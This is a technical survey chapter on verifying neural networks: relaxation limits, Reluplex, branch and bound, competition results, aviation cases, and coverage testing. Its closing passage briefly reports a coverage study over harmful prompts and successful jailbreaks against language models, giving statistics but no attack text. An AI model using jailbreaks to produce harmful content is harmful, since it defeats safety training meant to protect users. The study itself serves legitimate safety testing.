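The tightest convex shape around an unstable ReLU is a triangle, with the two pieces of the ReLU graph as its lower sides and the upper line from DeepPoly on top. A linear-programming solver can use the whole triangle, while back-substitution uses one lower line at a time. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each neuron separately, including those that start from the dual problem, can give tighter bounds than the triangle allows. They called this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*.

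The barrier applies to the running example. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the triangles for both ReLUs allow an output of 1.5. This point satisfies all the constraints and gives o = 3, so no method of this kind can prove o ≤ 2.5, whatever slopes it uses.

To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle problem exactly, with separate linear programs for the upper and lower bounds of every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The results below, for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, are percentages of test images that are misclassified or can be made so within the permitted change. An attack that searches for misclassified variants gives a minimum for this percentage, and each verifier gives a maximum. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, so it sometimes returned a range.

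| Training, and largest change per pixel | Found by attack | Exact solver | Triangle, solved exactly | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With verifier bounds, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the fast method could not rule out an error on 71.34% of the test images. Solving the triangle problem exactly reduced this only to 61.59%, but the exact solver showed that the true figure was at most 34.37%. Most of the looseness came from treating neurons separately, so better algorithms for the same relaxation could not have removed it. The last row shows that the barrier matters much less when developers train a network to be easy to verify, as a later section describes.

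Another theoretical question is which functions these methods can bound exactly if the designer is free to choose the network. Intervals fail even on some simple functions of one variable. For example, the absolute value of x can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, intervals give a range of 0 to 2, while linear bounds give the exact range, 0 to 1, because x cancels when the two upper lines are added. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by some ReLU network that DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation bound exactly, which is not true of intervals.

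According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), no single-neuron relaxation, not even the triangle, can find the exact range of a ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. For example, when both inputs are between 0 and 1, x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) has a maximum of 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5.

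### Relaxing several neurons together

A *multi-neuron relaxation* adds constraints that link several neurons. In the running example, a and b can't both be large, because the possible pairs (a, b) form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At these corners, p + q equals 2, 2, 0 and 0, which matches 1 + x1 each time. Because p + q is convex, it can't exceed 1 + x1 anywhere else in the diamond. So o ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2, where 2 is the true maximum, and this proves the property o ≤ 2.5.

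*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle relates p only to the sum a = x1 + x2. The paper's relaxation relates p to x1 and x2 individually, which allows the constraint p ≤ 1 + x2. This is sound because p is either 0 or x1 + x2, and neither can exceed 1 + x2 on these inputs. Similarly, q ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two constraints gives o ≤ 2. In experiments on image classifiers, a fast algorithm based on such constraints verified more images than any algorithm limited to triangles could.

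Mao and colleagues then proved that multi-neuron relaxations can't always find the exact bounds, even if they describe every layer with the smallest possible convex set. One of their examples has two inputs between −1 and 1. After the first layer, the reachable values of two neurons, u1 and u2, form a small triangle with two thin arms along the axes. The point (1, 1) is unreachable, but it lies halfway between the tips of the arms, so any convex set that contains both tips must also contain it. The remaining layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at that point and at least 1 at every reachable point. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore can't prove that the output is at least 0.5, even though it always is. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

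Relaxing several layers together doesn't solve the problem in general. For any fixed fraction below one, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which relaxing that fraction of the layers together fails. They build it by adding layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no group of jointly relaxed layers spans both halves of the original network. They also formalised all their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

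The paper calls this result a universal convex barrier and concludes that a complete verifier needs something besides convex relaxations, such as splitting the query into cases. Multi-neuron relaxations still help, because they can reduce the number of cases. For the function that returns the larger of two numbers, a fairly weak multi-neuron relaxation already gives the exact maximum of 1.

### What each method costs

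For a network with L fully connected layers of h neurons each and at most h inputs, one run takes about L·h² multiplications, and storing the weights takes L·h² numbers. The table gives the time and memory needed to bound every neuron, up to constant factors. In the table, r is the number of noise terms, which starts at the number of inputs and grows by one for every unstable neuron. C is the number of coefficient matrices that back-substitution holds in memory at once, and T is the number of optimisation steps.

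| Method | Bounds on o | Time | Memory besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | L·h² | h |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | −1 to 3 | L·h²·r | h·r |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly, CROWN) | 0 to 3 | L²·h³ | C·h² |
| Optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | 0 to 3 | T·L²·h³ | up to L²·h² |

In a network with L layers of h neurons, computing linear bounds for one neuron takes about L·h² operations, according to Singh and colleagues, so bounding all L·h neurons takes about L²·h³. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, this is about 10^11 operations, the same as 10,000 ordinary runs of the network. Graphics processors make this computation practical because they can bound all the neurons in a layer in parallel. Verifiers also save time by stopping the back-substitution after a few layers, or by using it only for neurons that intervals can't show to be stable.

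Zonotopes take about as long in the worst case, when nearly every neuron is unstable and r approaches L·h, and their memory use then grows to L·h². In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran DeepPoly and the zonotope method DeepZ with the same tool on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. DeepPoly completed a network of 13.6 million neurons, while the largest that DeepZ completed had 558,000.

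Memory is often the tighter limit for linear bounds too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The weights took up about 4 GB, but bounding the output for a batch of 2,048 input regions needed almost 27 GB. With α-CROWN, the slopes can take up the most space. Each bound may need its own slopes for all the ReLUs before it, so the number of slopes can grow with the square of the number of neurons. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin combined α-CROWN with case splitting, the slopes used more memory than the weights.

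The methods that overcome the barrier take even more computation. Solving the triangle problem exactly takes two linear programs per neuron. The tighter single-neuron relaxation can require exponentially many constraints as the number of inputs to the neuron grows, so practical algorithms add only the few that improve the bound most.

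## Splitting into cases until the property is proved or refuted

Linear bounds on the running example get no tighter than 3 because the same pair of formulas has to hold whether a ReLU is active (its input is positive) or inactive. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to bound exactly. A verifier can therefore split a query into cases, bound each one separately, and prove the property by proving it in every case. Checking every combination of states is infeasible for most networks, so the verifier has to keep the number of cases small.

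### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) aims to split as rarely as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with a value for each variable and adjusts variables that are outside their bounds until all the constraints hold or no adjustment can help. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output value to differ from the ReLU of the input value.

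Suppose we want to know whether the running example can output 1.5 or more. All variables start at 0, so o is too low. The solver raises o to 1.5, and p to 1.5 to match. But p's input a is still 0, so the solver raises a to 1.5 by setting x1 to 1 and x2 to 0.5. That makes b 0.5, so q must rise to 0.5, which brings o to 2. Every constraint now holds, so the solver has found a counterexample to o < 1.5 without splitting.

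If Reluplex had to repair the same ReLU five times, it split the query into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. Each split tightened the bounds on other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others.

The Reluplex solver was tested on the ACAS Xu networks, which take up less than 3 MB and which engineers were considering as a replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two general-purpose constraint solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

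The real properties took much longer. Property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. It also found a counterexample to Property 8, which restricts the advisories a network may give after "weak left" when the aircraft are far apart vertically. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

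Some counterexamples revealed a problem with the property rather than the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether some input in X violates the property is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in the class NP if an algorithm can check evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

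In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) used a list of which ReLUs are active as evidence of a violation. They didn't use the violating input itself, which anyone can check by running the network, because they pointed out that nothing in the original proof limits how many digits it might need. Given the list, the network is linear, and a linear-programming algorithm can find out in polynomial time whether a violation exists. Verification therefore takes only polynomial time for networks with a fixed number of ReLUs.

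The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses such as "A or B or not C" with "and", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the formula from these parts:

```
not A                1 - A
A or B or C          1 - ReLU(1 - A - B - C)
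all n clauses hold   the clause outputs add up to n
```

The ReLU keeps a clause's output at exactly 1 even if two or three of its terms are true. The input set is a box, so it also allows values between 0 and 1, such as 0.4. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork to exclude these values, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it failed to exclude some of them. Their replacement computes ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which, for x between 0 and 1, is zero only at 0 and 1. With this correction, the network has a violating input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

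Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear functions. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that without them, the problem reduces to a linear program.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and actual queries can be much easier. One benchmark in the 2026 competition turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks in this way, and four tools solved all of them.

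### Branch and bound

Today's leading verifiers combine splitting with the fast bounds from the previous section. This is *branch and bound*:

```
open cases = [the whole query]
while there are open cases:
    take one and compute its bounds
    if the bounds prove the property:      close the case
    else if an attack finds a violation:   stop and report it
    else:                                  split it into two new cases
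report "proved"
```

On the running example, two splits are enough to prove o ≤ 2.5:

```
all inputs            o ≤ 3    split on a
  a ≤ 0               o ≤ 2    proved
  a ≥ 0               o ≤ 3    split on b
    a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0      o ≤ 2    proved
    a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0      o ≤ 2    proved
```

If a ≤ 0, then p is 0 and o equals q, which is at most 2. If a ≥ 0, then p equals a, but q is still bounded by its upper line, so the bound on o is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. Splitting this second case on b makes q exact as well. Then o is x1 + x2 when b ≤ 0 and 2·x1 when b ≥ 0, so it is at most 2 in both cases.

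The two ReLUs allow four combinations, but the verifier needed only three cases because it closed a ≤ 0 without splitting on b. In a larger network, closing one case early can avoid a huge number of others. Splitting on a ReLU that barely affects the output doubles the work and hardly changes the bound, so verifiers try to estimate which split will help most.

The attack usually starts from a random input and follows the gradient towards a violation. Suppose the property were o ≤ 1.5 and the attack started at x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.1. Both ReLUs are active there and the output rises with x1, so the attack would increase x1 to 1, where the output is 2. A verifier can run such attacks before and during the search, since a single success ends the search.

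Branch and bound on ReLUs is complete if the verifier solves the final cases exactly. Once it has fixed every unstable ReLU, the remaining problem is a linear program. The search therefore always ends, though it may take too long to be practical.

### Using the split in the bounds

Assuming a ≤ 0 tells the verifier that p is 0 and also that x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The proof above didn't need the inequality, but other proofs do. Consider the property o ≥ x1, which α-CROWN proved without splitting. In the case a ≤ 0, back-substitution with slope α for the other ReLU gives:

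```
o - x1  ≥  α·(x1 - x2) - x1  =  (α - 1)·x1 - α·x2
```

Over the whole box, the right side can fall to −1 for any α. The best lower bound before the split was 0, so a verifier that ignored the inequality would get a worse bound by splitting.

A linear-programming solver can take the inequality into account, but solving a linear program for every case is slow. β-CROWN (2021) adds a multiple of the inequality to the bound instead. Since a ≤ 0, the product β·a is never positive for β ≥ 0, so adding it to the right side leaves a valid lower bound:

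```
o - x1  ≥  (α - 1)·x1 - α·x2 + β·(x1 + x2)
        =  (α + β - 1)·x1 + (β - α)·x2
```

When α and β are both 1/2, the right side is 0 for every input, which proves the case. β-CROWN adjusts α and β together by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for α alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the calculation consists of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once. The software library behind the verifier α,β-CROWN can batch up to hundreds of thousands of open cases.

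### Learning from closed cases

Suppose a verifier has proved that no counterexample makes ReLUs 3 and 7 both active. It can use this fact in two ways during the rest of the search.

One way to tighten the relaxation is to add a *cutting plane*, a linear constraint that every counterexample satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. Suppose no counterexample has ReLUs 3 and 7 both active. If z3 and z7 are each 1 when the corresponding ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, this fact becomes z3 + z7 ≤ 1. A relaxation lets these variables take fractional values, such as 0.8 for both, and the new constraint excludes that point. It can tighten the bounds even where the verifier has not split on either ReLU. GCP-CROWN (2022) made it possible to include cutting planes in bound propagation, and BICCOS (2024) derives them from cases that branch and bound has already closed.

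The other way is to store the fact as a rule for choosing cases, as SAT solvers do. These programs search for solutions to logical formulas and record the cause of each dead end so that they don't repeat it. NeuralSAT does this for networks. A SAT-style search assigns states to ReLUs, and a bound computation checks whether a violation is still possible. If not, NeuralSAT records the conflicting combination. For example, if it has recorded that ReLU 3 and ReLU 7 can't both be active, then when the search later makes ReLU 3 active, it can set ReLU 7 to inactive without computing any bounds.

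Short conflicts are much more useful than long ones. A conflict between two ReLUs rules out a quarter of all combinations, while a conflict among 40 rules out about one in a trillion. Reluplex already used a simpler form of this analysis. If it was eight splits deep and found a contradiction that followed from the fifth split, it could undo the last three at once.

### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also split the range of an input. In the running example, halving the range of x1 gives an upper bound of 4/3 for the negative half and 8/3 for the positive half. Halving the range of x2 within the positive half then gives a bound of 2.5 for each part, which is just enough for the proof. This proof also has three cases, but the bounds are looser than with ReLU splits. To prove o ≤ 2.1, the verifier would have to keep dividing the inputs, while the same two ReLU splits would still work.

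Splitting an input can tighten the bounds on every neuron at once, and it works for any nonlinear function. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs and about 10^925 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.

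A verifier can sometimes discard part of the input set without splitting. The linear bound on the running example is o ≤ x1 + 2, so an output above 2.5 would require x1 > 0.5. The verifier can drop all other inputs and recompute the bounds for x1 between 0.5 and 1. Each ReLU's input then lies between −0.5 and 2, the upper lines become steeper, and the new bound is 0.8·(2·x1 + 1), which is at most 2.4. This proves the property without splitting on any ReLU. α,β-CROWN has included a technique of this kind, Clip-and-Verify, since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clip-and-Verify can reduce running time by more than half on queries about the stability of neural controllers.

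### The 2026 competition

The annual competition gives the best public comparison of these tools. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues evaluated 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team could choose between machines with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processors. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout or "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The regular track, the main part of the competition, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others received a proportional share, so the maximum total was 2,400.

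The table lists the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that came ninth.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved, of 3,373 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 665.3 |

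α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. A later section covers Vibecheck, whose code an AI system wrote, and the wrong answers that some tools gave.

SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. That fits the theory, since an attack needs to find only one bad input, while a proof has to cover every allowed input. But the lack of splitting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and solved nothing in eight of the benchmarks, including some that most other tools solved easily.

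The winner solved 94% of the queries, but it could solve a larger or smaller share of an auditor's queries. Almost a third of the competition's queries (1,080) came from the safeNLP benchmark, whose classifiers have only 128 ReLUs. The organisers of two image benchmarks removed every image that CROWN could verify without splitting, which made the remaining set harder than a random sample. Other choices made the competition easier. The time limits for a benchmark normally couldn't total more than six hours, which discourages queries that need days. The regular track also included only benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, and the α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of the 24.

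Tuning also affects the results. Each team supplied the settings for its own tool, and many chose different methods for different benchmarks. An auditor with a new network would have to find good settings without knowing the benchmark in advance. SuperSimple's developer built it partly to estimate what someone without specialist knowledge could achieve. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool doesn't need to be tuned for each benchmark.

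The results still show clear progress on a fixed set of problems. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Newer hardware explains part of the improvement over Reluplex, which needed hours for many of its proofs.

Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16, the largest network in a common image benchmark, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it. Some of those queries allow only a few pixels to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The road-sign networks have at most 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 queries about them, but no tool proved any of the other nine. Those networks use a function that jumps between −1 and 1, which is hard to enclose tightly between straight lines.

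### Aviation and the advantage of few inputs

These methods suit aviation because manufacturers have to convince a regulator that a system is safe before they can use it. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*.

Collins Aerospace also contributed a realistic competition benchmark. The benchmark's three networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, using sensor readings from several recent times. With good estimates, airlines could replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule. In some queries, 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate may move only by a limited amount. Others require that the estimate change in the right direction when readings shift, or that it stay within an expected range for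 given ranges of inputs. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

Another application is a warning system that tells pilots whether a runway is long enough to land on. A small network can estimate the braking distance with less computation than the program it replaces, but a mistake could send an aircraft off the end of the runway. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* explains the analysis with a toy network of 12 ReLUs. The network's six inputs are aircraft weight, aircraft speed, temperature, altitude, wind and runway slope.

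The property is that one of the two possible recommendations always scores higher than the other over a whole box of inputs. Interval analysis puts the difference between the scores between −6,171 and 5,000, so it raises an alarm. As in the running example, the bounds combine values that cannot occur together. The upper bound on one neuron in the last hidden layer uses an output of 119 for an earlier neuron, while the upper bound on another uses 0 for that same neuron. Urban next turns to a domain that tracks relations between neurons. Splitting would also settle the question, because intervals already show that one ReLU is always inactive, and the other 11 allow at most 2,048 combinations of active and inactive states.

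Having few inputs limits the number of cases, even when there are many more ReLUs. Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary. With two inputs, each boundary is a line, and 50 lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, although 50 ReLUs have about 10^15 combinations of states. With five inputs, as in an ACAS Xu network, the maximum is about 2.4 million pieces. Each later layer can divide every existing piece into up to that many again, so the network, which has six layers of 50 ReLUs, can reach at most about 10^38 of its 10^90 combinations. That is still far too many to list, but bounds settle most of them in large groups. Reluplex's 41 proofs of Property 1 took about 1.5 million splits in total.

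Proofs are also more meaningful for networks with few inputs. An ACAS Xu query can cover every encounter within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed, because five intervals describe them all. The Collins networks take 400 to 800 numbers, and their robustness queries vary at most 16 of them around a recorded example, so each proof covers only situations close to that example.

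## Searching for violations with symbolic execution and coverage tests

Software testers use symbolic execution and coverage tests to look for inputs that violate a property. Symbolic execution follows a program path by path, and coverage tests show testers where to aim new tests. Researchers have adapted both methods to neural networks.

In a ReLU network, a path is one pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. Each ReLU adds a linear inequality to the path condition, and along the path the output is a linear function of the inputs. The running example, o = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between −1 and 1, has four paths:

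| Path condition | Output | An input with o > 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | 2·x1 | (1, 0) gives 2 |
| x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | (0.6, 1) gives 1.6 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | x1 − x2 | (0.6, −1) gives 1.6 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | none |

To look for violations of the stricter property o ≤ 1.5, the tool adds o > 1.5 to each path condition and passes the result to a linear solver. On the path where both ReLUs are active, the added constraint becomes 2·x1 > 1.5, so the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 violates the property. For the original property, o ≤ 2.5, the tool adds o > 2.5 instead, and no path has a solution. The four paths cover every input, so this proves the original property.

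Random testing would also find a violation of o ≤ 1.5 quickly, because about 14% of the allowed inputs violate it. If the property were o ≤ 1.99, only about one random input in 400 would violate it, but the solver would still need at most four queries.

Some of the 2^n patterns of a network with n ReLUs may be impossible. Adding a third ReLU with input x1 to the running example allows eight patterns, but only six can occur. Since x1 is half the sum of the other two ReLUs' inputs, it must be positive when both of those are positive, and it can't be positive when neither is. For one layer of n ReLUs that reads d inputs, the number of possible patterns is at most:

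```
C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d)
```

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n ReLUs. For 50 ReLUs and two inputs, this gives the limit of 1,276 mentioned earlier. But when there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, which is common for images, the limit is the full 2^n. A layer of 100 ReLUs that reads a 784-pixel image may have all 2^100 patterns, far too many to check one by one. Branch and bound can rule out violations on many paths with a single bound. Symbolic testers instead follow a few chosen paths and don't try to prove that no violation exists.

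### Following a few paths

In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) translated a ReLU network into an ordinary program and followed only the path that a given image takes. Their tool, DeepCheck, lets one or two pixels vary and keeps the rest at their original values. It then uses a solver to look for new pixel values that change the label without switching any ReLU on or off.

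In the running example, at x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.1, both ReLUs are active and the output is 0.4. If x1 is free, the conditions are x1 > −0.1, x1 > 0.1 and 2·x1 > 1.5, and the solver can return x1 = 1. If x2 is free instead, there is no solution, because x2 doesn't affect the output along this path.

Gopinath and colleagues tested DeepCheck on ten images of handwritten digits and a network with 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons. For every image, changing a single pixel could change the label. One image of a 3 had only one such pixel. DeepCheck took 346 attempts to find it when scanning the image from the top left, but the pixel ranked 21st when DeepCheck ordered pixels by their value multiplied by their coefficient in the label's score. For attacks on two pixels, the tool tried all 741 pairs of each image's 39 top-ranked pixels, and between 48 and 651 of those pairs worked.

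These results come from a tiny network that was only 92% accurate. Gopinath and colleagues found that, even at this size, building a single path condition could take considerable time and one free pixel could strain a standard solver. The method also misses every violation on another path. In the running example, it would find nothing if it started at x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0, because the output is 0 everywhere on that path.

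*Concolic testing*, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", moves from path to path. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepConcolic, a tool that runs the network on an existing test and picks a neuron that no test has activated. It then solves a linear program to find the nearest input that activates this neuron while every neuron in earlier layers keeps its state. In the running example, the input (0.2, 0.5) leaves the second ReLU inactive. The nearest input at which x1 − x2 reaches 0 is (0.35, 0.35), so x1 and x2 each change by 0.15. The tool adds the new input to its tests and repeats the process.

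DeepConcolic finally checks the tests for *adversarial examples*, inputs that are close to a correctly classified one but get a different label. On a digit classifier, when it measured closeness by the largest change to any pixel, its tests activated 97.60% of the neurons, and 13.93% of the tests were adversarial. When it measured closeness by the number of changed pixels, its tests activated 95.91% of the neurons, but only 0.53% of the tests were adversarial, so activating most of the neurons did not guarantee finding many errors.

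*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method by Agarwal and others that approximates a network with a decision tree and runs symbolic execution on the tree. The method tests for discrimination by searching for pairs of people who differ only in an attribute such as gender or race but get different decisions. A tree has far fewer paths than a network, but it is only an approximation, so an auditor has to run each pair on the network itself.

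### Neuron coverage

*Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it because ordinary code coverage is almost useless for networks, where nearly every input runs every line of code. Ten random inputs reached 100% code coverage on each of 15 networks, but neuron coverage was at most 33.1%, and it was 0.3% for the largest network, an image classifier with 94,059 neurons.

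Tests with high neuron coverage can still miss simple errors. In the running example, with a threshold of 0, the single test x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.1 activates both ReLUs and gives 100% coverage. This test exercises only one of the four paths and misses the violations of o ≤ 1.5 even on that path.

DeepXplore tests several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree, so nobody has to label the inputs by hand. It starts from an input on which they all agree and repeatedly changes it by following a gradient. Each change is meant to move one network's prediction away from the original label while the other networks' predictions stay the same, and to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. Users can restrict the changes, for example to lightening or darkening an image.

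DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, starting from 2,000 inputs for each. In one, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version. The method can't detect an error that all the networks share.

Coverage probably did little to increase the number of disagreements. In three comparisons on digit classifiers, including it in the search raised neuron coverage by only one or two percentage points and reduced disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile because the images became more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance from the starting image, which can increase even if the search finds no new kind of error.

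Other researchers soon proposed finer criteria. One divides the range of values each neuron takes in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Neuron boundary coverage* counts how often the tests push neurons outside that range. Another adapts modified condition/decision coverage by checking whether a change in one neuron's sign can change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide a tool that measures six such criteria, which they recommend for assessing tests and inspecting a network's internals.

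### Does coverage find errors?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that these criteria divide up, while natural inputs are very sparse in it. If so, a test that reaches a new part of the space is no more likely to find an error than one that doesn't, and it may look nothing like the inputs the network receives in use.

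Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a larger experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They gave two standard gradient attacks an extra term that spreads activity more evenly across a layer's neurons, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this term, they generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks with 478 to 563,210 neurons. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and attack success rate, one for each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold.

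Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Both strong positive correlations came from the same network and attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for the same pair was −0.67, so the choice of threshold could reverse the conclusion. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural, with 44 of 64 correlations negative. In some cases it pushed the network's predictions towards a few classes.

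The average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. Some decline is unsurprising, because an attack that also has to spread activity has less freedom to cause errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence against maximising coverage than against measuring it on existing tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues "do not claim that NC [neuron coverage] is useless", but they warn against making it the objective when generating tests.

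*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) finds that neuron-based coverage criteria complement measures of how much a test differs from the training data, and identifies situations in which each is useful. This supports using coverage as one signal among several, but doesn't show that a high coverage score is evidence of a network's safety.

### Coverage criteria for language models

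Work on transformers has confirmed much of the earlier criticism. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, usually by changing characters or words. One version kept the model's answer the same, and the other made it wrong. If coverage detected errors, adding the texts that caused errors should have raised it much more than adding the harmless ones.

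The difference averaged only 0.32%. In decoder-only models, the kind behind most chatbots, harmless changes raised neuron boundary coverage by 0.216 and error-causing changes raised it by 0.221. Most of the gain came simply from adding new texts. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of adversarial examples by less than 5%.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with equally large but repetitive sets, made by slightly altering a small sample of those texts. For Llama-2, neuron boundary coverage was 0.450 on the original texts and 0.263 on the repetitive set. Across all models and criteria, coverage ranked sets by variety as expected in 44 of 56 cases. An auditor could therefore use coverage to notice when a large test set is mostly repetitive.

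The exceptions came mainly from NLC, a newer criterion based on how neurons in a layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* criticises NLC because its score can fall when a tester adds tests and can depend on the order of the tests. Ren and colleagues also saw the score fall, from 0.188 to 0.154, when they added one set of error-causing texts for the model T5.

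In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure only activity relevant to safety. They run a model on 100 harmful prompts and extract the 64 main directions in which its internal states vary. Their six criteria measure how fully a set of test prompts covers these directions and their combinations. They compare these criteria with five neuron-level ones on three models of about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in coverage when they add different kinds of prompt to a set of harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safety training.

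| Prompts added | Neuron-level criteria | RACC criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | +21.6% | +0.8% |
| More harmful requests | +8.7% | +5.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% | +7.7% |

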